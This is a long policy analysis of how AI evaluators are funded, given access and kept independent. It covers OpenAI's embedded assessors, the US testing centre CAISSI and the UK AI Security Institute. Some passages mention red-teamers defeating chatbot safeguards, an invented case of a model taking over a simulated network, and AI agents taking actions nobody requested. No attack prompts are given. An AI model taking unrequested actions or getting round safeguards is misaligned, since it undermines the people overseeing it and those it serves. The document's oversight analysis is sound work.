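Apollo has already made its complaints public. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that remains the scope, Apollo can hardly settle its third claim, about what models have done during internal use. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. The public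 learned of the problem less than three weeks after the announcement, rather than from the limitations section of a report the following spring. But OpenAI still controls the access, and so far the complaint has brought it only some bad publicity.

The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so executives cannot keep a serious problem from the directors by classing it as confidential. This could be the most valuable protection if the committee is willing to act, since its members will know about dangers in internal models that Transluce cannot mention in public. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the committee had responded to such a warning without knowing what it was.

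### Altman's promise and the Forum's letter

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people in the field, and Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for outsiders to work inside AI companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with its open letter, in which it tried to specify what such promises should mean. Besides the conditions on independence, funding and redaction, it asked companies to admit several organisations with expertise in different risks, and to let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. It wanted these organisations to examine training, safeguards, oversight and serious incidents as well as the models. More than 100 people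 had signed the letter when it was published, and Transluce later put the number at over 200.

OpenAI's programme meets some of these conditions. It has four assessors with different specialities, and at least two of them can describe their terms openly. But they are less separate than they look. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. The programme falls furthest short on access, since the letter calls for evaluators to see as much as the company's own senior risk assessors do.

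Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired employees, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started the programme voluntarily and thought it had chosen good partners, but agreed that the programme did not meet the pledge.

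Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the depth of the access, saying that assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, and can seek official statements about things they learn informally.

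OpenAI is right that giving four outside teams unrestricted access to its systems would create new ways for secrets to leak. METR's stolen key shows that evaluators are targets too. Many ordinary employees probably never see the training records that METR will examine, so in some respects the assessors have more access than employees do. But they can look closely only at material that someone has already judged relevant. An employee can come across a problem by chance in a Slack thread about something else, but an assessor can't ask to see a thread without knowing it exists.

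The need for secrecy is also a weaker reason to restrict what assessors read than it first appears, because OpenAI already has confidentiality terms, approval of staff and a chance to seek redactions before publication. The restrictions add protection mainly against theft and deliberate leaks. Letting assessors search Slack in a supervised room, without copying from it, would deal with much of that risk. Despite the lack of standards, OpenAI had proposals to work from. The Forum's letter was two months old when OpenAI announced its programme, and Apollo had also published its principles, though a developer might fairly dispute both because evaluators wrote them.

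Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluation to the resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants, which is a useful comparison for thinking about access. Those inspectors work for a federal regulator, and a plant's owner cannot shorten their stay or choose which part of the reactor they look at. OpenAI's assessors have access on the company's terms, and that would still be true if a charity paid for everything, including the computers.

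### The White House accord and the hired auditor

Under the accord that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, each is to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's firing of safety staff showed the danger of relying on these commitments.

OpenAI says that its embedded assessments fulfil commitments it made under the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. Whether they also meet the December deadline depends on what counts as hiring an auditor. METR won't take a fee, so OpenAI could not hire it in the ordinary sense, but if an unpaid agreement is enough, OpenAI met the deadline six weeks early. Either way, the public will have little to read by the deadline, because Transluce's six weeks end in January and Apollo's four months would run to mid-March even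 if its team had started on the day of the announcement.

The table compares an auditor whom the company hires with an evaluator whom charitable donors fund to do the same work inside the company.

| Channel of influence | Hired auditor | Charity-funded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Company and auditor settle it in the contract | Evaluator can propose questions, but needs the company's consent |
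| Choice of evaluator | Company chooses among firms that want the work | Donors decide which groups exist, and the company chooses among them |
| Access | Company decides | Company decides |
| Publication | Contract decides | Contract decides for internal findings; evaluator is free to publish tests of public models |
| Renewal of money | Company | Donors |
| Staff's own prospects | Jobs at the company or its competitors | The same, plus jobs at other groups the donors support |

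Charity funding has its largest effect on how the evaluator's money is renewed. It also gives the evaluator somewhat more say over the question and makes leaving easier. If OpenAI refused Transluce something essential, Transluce could end the pilot and explain why without losing a fee. A hired auditor that did the same would lose income and might have to dismiss staff.

A hired auditor has advantages too. Its contract can require it to cover a fixed list of subjects every year, including dull ones, whereas METR and Transluce choose work that interests them and their donors. Fee income also grows as more companies need audits, while donors may lose interest or lose their money.

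Keeping a team of six inside each of the accord's six signatories all year would take 36 people, or about $17 million at AVERI's cost per employee and $33 million at twice that. Coefficient Giving could afford either, so cost alone does not require companies to pay. But donors cannot buy the right to enter, and the accord does not settle how much a company must show its auditor. A charity-funded evaluator with Transluce's right to report refusals could tell the public more than a hired auditor bound by OpenAI's 2025 confidentiality clause. But a hired auditor with a guaranteed three-year term, full access and the same right to report refusals would probably be more useful than an evaluator whom the company does not pay and can decline to invite back.

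## The US testing centre CAISSI: a reviewer funded and directed by the executive

CAISSI, a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests unreleased models only if their developers agree. The government could give it a right of access to those models, which donors cannot buy for an evaluator, but has not done so. In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Developers do not pay for its work, so the strongest pressure on it comes from the officials who choose its director and give it orders.

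### A centre without a law behind it

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 on President Joe Biden's instructions and called it the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and technical standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

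The centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Its names are a poor guide to its work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre kept testing models after its 2025 name change and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, although people expected the change to turn it from safety to speeding up the industry.

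The centre began with a presidential order, and Congress has never established it by law. An administration can therefore rename it, reorganise it or change its duties without a vote. Congress does control its funding, and appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, with no minimum, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an April request from House members for full funding of NIST's AI work, lists the $10 million as part of $55 million for AI research and measurement, in a total NIST budget of $1.85 billion.

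The centre's annual budget of $10 million is small for this field. At AVERI's cost per employee, it would pay for about 21 people and leave nothing for computing. A programme of 18 reviews a year would cost about $26 million even at the lower estimate. The British government spends about eight times the centre's budget on its own institute, and METR raised seven times that budget in six months.

#### Testing by agreement

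The centre gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers, which allow joint research and testing before and after release. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That month the centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan, so a change of government can alter the terms of a review even with the same developer and evaluator.

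The centre has a larger role than its budget suggests. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described it as the hub for model testing across the government. It chairs a taskforce whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health. Its research agreements with outside evaluators, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, give it access to private tests.

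Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre is not independent of industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She is right about access, since a developer that disliked a finding could decline the next test. But developers cannot cut the centre's funding, and the interference in its work during 2026 came from the administration.

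### April: a director replaced within days

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. According to Mitchell, it chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing his new-staff paperwork. Fall had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Axios reported that officials had pushed Burns out after four days. The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

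Burns had come from Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. If Burns lost the post for that reason, the dispute affected the choice of evaluator, and other testers could conclude that having worked for a company in conflict with the administration might end their careers in government.

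There was also a legitimate reason to hesitate over Burns, who had just left Anthropic. A reasonable outsider might well trust a review of Claude less if Burns were in charge of it. The usual remedy would be for him to sell any shares and recuse himself from reviews of Anthropic's models. The department did not say publicly that it had considered this.

A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, would have had to begin on the day the department made its choice to protect Burns. Requiring an outside board to approve both the appointment and the dismissal would have worked better. A fixed-term rule also needs to limit dismissal explicitly, since a president may dismiss FBI directors before their ten-year terms end, as Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

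### June: the end of public reports

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, ordering the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days.

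A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The Journal's anonymous sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not directly defend the instruction.

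This was meant to be a pause, but the centre still wasn't publishing its research in November. The administration had clearly influenced publication without needing to change any findings. A legal duty to publish by a deadline would have prevented this, because Cairncross and his colleagues could not have overridden a statute with an instruction. The duty would need an exception for real secrets.

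The order also affects which dangers are tested. The new classified process covers hacking, so it cannot replace public reports on other dangers, including the biological weapons that worried officials. The Journal's sources expected the centre to keep testing models internally, but some officials thought the order had given the centre's work to a new group.

That group has few checks on it. In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the NSA's director helps to write the classified standard and then decides alone which models meet it. The NSA could mistakenly delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through without the extra precautions. Since the standard is secret, developers cannot check whether the NSA treats them all alike.

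### July: another director leaves

Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason, so it is unclear whether he left over the ban on publishing, for another job, or because he was asked to.

Fall had not had much power. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre played only a minor part in that summer's big decisions. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people the president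 listens to, including the treasury secretary, the chief of staff and several business leaders.

A larger budget and a legal right to publish might have made the job more attractive to Fall, but a fixed term would not have kept him once he wanted to leave. The long vacancy after he left was easier to prevent. The head of NIST has been acting director since, which affects both the choice of evaluator and the staff's prospects. Whoever runs NIST has to protect a budget 185 times as large as the centre's, and has a strong reason not to quarrel with the White House over one report. An outside board could have appointed a temporary director with no other agency to protect, and a legal deadline could have forced the department to name a permanent one.

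### August: questions from Congress

The first objection from Congress had come before Fall left. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd's reasons were mainly commercial. He said that researchers and developers build on published tests, and that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

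Five Democratic senators followed on 3 August with a letter to the administration, calling its restrictions on access to the most capable models "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked which agencies and officials were responsible for judging a model's risk and what part the centre played, which would have been fairly clear before the new process existed.

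Ten days later, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick about the vacancy and about reporting that the centre had left content manipulation, such as propaganda and censorship, out of its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published his questions, with a deadline of 1 September for answers.

If the reporting was correct, someone had influenced either the choice of questions, by removing a subject from the tests, or publication, by removing it from the results. Worries about hackers and biological weapons don't explain either, because learning that a Chinese model repeats government propaganda doesn't make anyone more dangerous. A duty to publish would therefore have to list the subjects each report must cover. Otherwise, officials could comply by publishing only the findings they liked.

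Letters like these put some political pressure on an administration, but a member of Congress who writes one cannot compel an answer. A law could require the centre's director to report to the relevant committees at fixed intervals, including on any findings officials had withheld.

In the same month, the administration finished its voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore could not read the results of government tests or the framework for conducting them.

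### October and November: reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). About six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the directorship, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

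On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials told AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in practice or a substitute for it.

Either version gives Kratsios and Cairncross several ways to influence the testers. People who report to them will presumably take their priorities from them, show them findings first and rely on them for support when the administration plans its next budget. Cairncross had already helped to stop the public reports. An informal arrangement is worse in one way than a formal transfer, because it may leave no record. If an adviser telephoned a tester and suggested calling a result "preliminary", an investigator might never find out.

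An inspector with access to drafts and the power to interview staff could deter officials from interfering with findings, especially if the law also required them to put instructions about findings in writing. An outside board could set the testing programme, so that White House advisers could request a test but not cancel one. With a multi-year appropriation, the centre would need to renew its funding less often and could keep its staff for several years after publishing something the White House disliked.

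#### Muted findings or more influence

Critics told AP that the administration might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that staff cuts at agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

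Others told AP that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The summer's events partly support this view. The centre tested Anthropic's model but then had little influence over what happened to it, so good testing was wasted. Its leaders might have had more influence if their offices had been near the decision-makers. The centre's budget of $10 million a year is also typical of a unit with no powerful defender.

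A centre that advises the president privately may benefit from working close to him, and may stop a dangerous release. But outsiders would learn nothing from its reviews and could not tell whether officials had ignored them. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but with the reports withheld, such evidence would be unlikely to surface even if it existed.

This is more serious because six companies had just promised safety measures in the White House accord, and the administration has not explained how it will check whether they keep their promises. The centre would be a natural choice for the job, since it is the government's most experienced tester of these companies' models. But if it reported only to the White House, the public would have to rely on the administration's account as well as the companies'.

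### Secrecy, and what a public summary could say

Some findings should stay secret. A report explaining how a model broke into a hospital's network, and which prompts got round its refusals, would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. A detailed account of the government's methods would show hostile states what the government can and cannot detect. Budd accepted much of this. In his letter asking for publication, he also praised the NSA's expertise and warned about foreign theft of American technology.

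The centre could still report on models in the format the five senators requested for the administration's reply to them, an unclassified document "with a classified annex if necessary".

As an invented example, suppose the centre spends ten days on an unreleased model. The model takes over a simulated company network in three attempts out of ten, and testers get round its safeguards within an afternoon. The two parts of the report might divide the material like this:

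| Public summary | Classified annex |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the model, dates of the tests | Exact scores and full records of the attempts |
| Dangers tested, and any the centre wanted to test but could not | Test questions and the design of the simulated network |
| The model exceeded the government's threshold for hacking | The software weaknesses it exploited |
| Testers defeated its safeguards | The prompts that defeated them |
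| Whether the developer fixed the problem before release | How the fix works and its remaining weaknesses |

FAS proposes that assessors give one of three verdicts for each standard: the model exceeds the threshold, it does not, or the result is undetermined. FAS would put these verdicts in a classified report, but the government could usually publish them safely. From the published verdicts, hospitals would know to be careful and a competitor's customers would know what to ask, while an attacker would learn very little.

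Disclosure is harder when anyone can download the model, because even a one-line statement that it helps with biological weapons could attract people who want to make them. The centre might reasonably delay that statement while officials warned laboratories and suppliers. It could still publish the date of the test and say that it was withholding a result.

The main weakness is that if White House advisers decide what goes in the classified annex, they could use it to hide results that are embarrassing rather than dangerous. The law could let an inspector with security clearance compare the annex with the public summary and tell Congress whether the summary is fair. It could also require the summary to be published by the day the model goes on sale, because a later warning would be of little use to people who had already bought it.

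### Bills to give the centre a legal footing

In February 2026, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The bill would authorise the centre to develop standards, tests and transparency guidelines with industry, all voluntary.

A House bill has gone further through Congress. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's limit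 on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill.

Twenty million dollars would still not cover 18 reviews a year at the lower estimate, while $100 million would cover them nearly four times over. An authorisation only permits spending. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, normally each year, so six years of authorised funding would not give the centre the security of a multi-year appropriation. Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would protect the findings only if the law also required the centre to publish them and set some limit on dismissing the director.

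Compulsory reviews would probably require a broader bill. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were drafting one that would give the centre legal status, include safety provisions for the most capable models, and override many state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, it could cancel the yearly outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028, and a federal centre with voluntary access would be a poor replacement for them. In August, another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to consider and amend the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill, in September. After the attack on Hugging Face, he hoped to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

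#### Assessors outside the government

FAS suggests keeping the final decision with the NSA but giving the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Universities or non-profits usually run these centres under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work. The centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearance, and developers could not offer them fees. FAS puts the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, though it says a firm figure would need a formal estimate.

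This would provide a second opinion on whether a model meets the standard. It would do much less to reduce the executive's influence, because the Defense Department would pay the assessors and receive their reports in secret. A laboratory that relied on the department for most of its income could feel the same pressure to get its funding renewed as an evaluator with one large donor. Hatheway would move assessment further from government, to independent institutes that receive public and philanthropic money and publish their methods and results.

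### Why OpenAI wants its tester to have more money

OpenAI called for a stronger centre in early June, a week before the news about the public reports, and has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It has good reasons. GPT-5.6 had to wait while officials argued, and a company facing such a delay might well prefer technical tests by people who understand the model. A favourable result from a government tester would also reassure customers more than OpenAI's own word. If Congress decided that one capable federal centre made state laws unnecessary, OpenAI would have fewer rules to follow.

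The request does not show that the centre is lenient towards OpenAI, since an incompetent tester is bad for everyone. Congress would supply the money, so OpenAI would not be paying its reviewer, whereas it would pay a private auditor under contract. But if the centre came to rely on OpenAI's lobbying to increase its budget, its leaders would have a reason to avoid offending the company, and the fifth channel, renewal of money, would again operate, this time through Congress.

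OpenAI could reduce that risk by also asking for protections that would inconvenience it, such as a duty to publish findings about its models and a right of access that it could not withdraw. Multi-year budgets would also help, because the centre would need its supporters in the industry less often.

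## The UK AI Security Institute: testing and grant-making inside a ministry

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget and still publishes its research, but its legal position is no stronger. No law entitles it to access unreleased models or requires it to report what it finds, and it belongs to a government that wants investment from the companies whose models AISI tests. AISI also gives grants to outside researchers, including METR, and AI companies have paid for part of its largest grant programme.

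### A team at the centre of government

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in November 2023 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, took over AISI along with AI strategy and the job of spreading AI through the civil service, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A directorate is a division of a ministry with no separate legal existence, so Burnham could move AISI without a vote in Parliament. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that, seven weeks after the breakup, ministers admitted they had still not decided where some other parts of the old department would go.

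The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although it pays less than the private sector. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

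AISI's budget is a little over £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which is nearly two years' spending at that rate. The announcement doesn't give the number of years the money has to cover.

### Access that depends on two governments

Developers choose whether to let AISI test their models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change this.

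In early September 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, had also helped to stop CAISSI's public reports. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

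Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, lobbied against the request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so AISI had lacked access to Anthropic's newest models for more than a month.

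Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but he would not promise that the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The episode exposed a weakness that AISI's funding could not fix. British taxpayers had paid for the testers, and the developers had cooperated for years, but one developer stopped when a foreign government asked it to. A British law would help only in part. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it, but if the White House told the company not to share the model, the company would probably delay its British launch and AISI would still be unable to test it.

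### What AISI publishes

In its public description of its work, AISI does not say who approves its reports. Its staff are civil servants who answer to a minister, so the minister can presumably stop a report. A developer may also attach conditions when it hands over an unreleased model. Outsiders can't tell which of these restrictions matters more.

Without a published rule, practice has varied. In May 2024 AISI released test results for five models, identified only by colour names. Simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five, but AISI did not say which companies had built them. Later that year AISI and its US counterpart published joint reports on two named models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Naming the models is much more useful to a customer choosing between them, and AISI was evidently able to do so when the developers agreed.

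AISI's more recent publications include a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. It has also compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed ones. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI's testers have also reported AI agents taking actions that nobody had asked them to take.

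The public knows less about the results of individual pre-release tests. Readers can't tell from the phrase "dozens of vulnerabilities" which models had them or whether the developers fixed them before launch. AISI could publish both facts once a model is on sale without revealing how an attack works.

### Security and growth under one roof

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it. He said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not look at bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with a narrower remit unless it was already doing little on bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the explicit exclusion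 of bias.

In this case ministers openly controlled which questions the institute studied, with much the same effect as donors' priorities at Coefficient Giving. The largest charitable funder and the best-funded government tester both put catastrophic and criminal misuse ahead of discrimination, so a model that treats some users unfairly could pass through both systems without anyone checking for it.

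On the day of the name change, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It signed a similar one with OpenAI that July, and AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Ministers therefore want the same few companies to provide models for testing, software for the civil service and investment.

Some officials have worked on both AI security and economic growth. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back for personal reasons, Narayan praised her for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to Burnham's AI Taskforce,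 which is meant to set strategy and promote growth.

This closeness has advantages. AISI's job posting *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* advertises "direct lines to No. 10", and a prime minister who hears directly from a tester is more likely to act on a warning. Honest testing may also help the economy, as the Treasury argues, because investors and customers want to know that AI products are secure.

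The two aims conflict when a finding threatens a deal. Suppose AISI finds in March that a new model is dangerously good at hacking, and its developer plans to announce a large British data centre in April. Ministers could protect the announcement by delaying the report until May, without changing its contents, and the officials involved might sincerely believe that they were only avoiding confusion.

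One of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals could add to the problem. They want AISI to help British AI testing and certification companies grow through shared software and government contracts. AISI is well placed to do this because its free testing software, Inspect, is already popular with other countries' institutes and independent evaluators. But AISI would then be promoting part of the AI industry while judging AI developers, and the companies it promoted would be looking for work from those developers.

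### The Alignment Project

AISI funds people outside government to work on questions it cannot cover itself. One programme funds research on what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, energy grids and other systems that society relies on. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the programme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, about £4 million in total, so nearly every project must have received close to the maximum.

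The Alignment Project is almost seven times as large and funds alignment research, not reviews of particular models. AISI launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, and new partners later added £12 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total as £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, or about 21%.

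The other contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. AISI does not publish how much each gave, so readers cannot work out how much of the programme AI companies paid for or how much their withdrawal would harm it.

#### How AISI chose the projects

AISI received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or at most 7.5%, with an average grant of about £450,000. The winners include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building an AI system designed to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own. Another winner, a group led by economists at Yale and MIT, is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

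*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the review procedure for grant proposals. AISI researchers known as research sponsors read the first, short proposals. They had to judge a proposal relevant, feasible, innovative, useful in practice and within the team's abilities for it to pass. Each shortlisted team then had about three weeks to improve its plan with help from a sponsor.

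The sponsors had no part in the final assessment. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI said this was to avoid "advocacy bias", since a sponsor who had spent three weeks on a proposal would want it to win. This is a sensible precaution, and a stronger one than Coefficient has for organisations that its own staff helped to start. But sponsors still influenced which proposals reached the panel and helped shape them beforehand.

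#### What the contributors can influence

OpenAI said that its money would not affect the choice of projects and would only increase the number of approved teams that AISI could support, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. But the rules for applicants allow "certain funders", which they do not name, to use their own scoring methods. Those funders would need to see applications to score them, so some contributors probably read at least some of the proposals. The rules date from August 2025, before OpenAI joined, and AISI may have agreed different terms with it.

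This would matter most if a developer could reject work that might embarrass it. OpenAI might worry about a project to show that its favourite safety method fails, for example, though it is unlikely to worry about one to make training more predictable. Other contributors could still fund the project that worried OpenAI, an advantage of a coalition over a single donor, but only if OpenAI's low score did not count against the project with the others. AISI could settle the question by stating which contributors see applications and whether any contributor can exclude an application.

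AISI told applicants that it would set any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on who funded the project and what type it was, and advised them to check with the funder before releasing results. Companies that received venture capital instead of a grant could face extra commercial limits. Two academics doing similar work under the same programme could therefore face different limits on publishing, and neither would have known the terms when applying.

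Grantees own what they invent, but they must give the project a free worldwide licence that it may pass on to others. Read literally, this term would let AISI share a grantee's method with a developer that contributed to the fund. That would be good if the method made models safer, but it would also give developers a practical reason to contribute.

AISI's grants come with conditions. It normally pays monthly in arrears after teams report on their milestones, and teams usually have a monthly call with their sponsor. If a team can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. These conditions protect public money from waste, but they are awkward for research whose most valuable result may be that the original plan doesn't work. They also take up the time of AISI's experts. A technical staff of little more than 100 has to cover monthly calls for 60 projects. Cavanaugh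 and Camilleri warn against overstretching these people and suggest that AISI should not try to become a research funder.

AISI originally said it would open a second round in summer 2026. The programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. An evaluator could not rely on such an unpredictable fund to pay its staff. Researchers who had counted on the second round would have had to look for funding elsewhere, and few other funders are as large.

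### The biosecurity laboratory and gifts in kind

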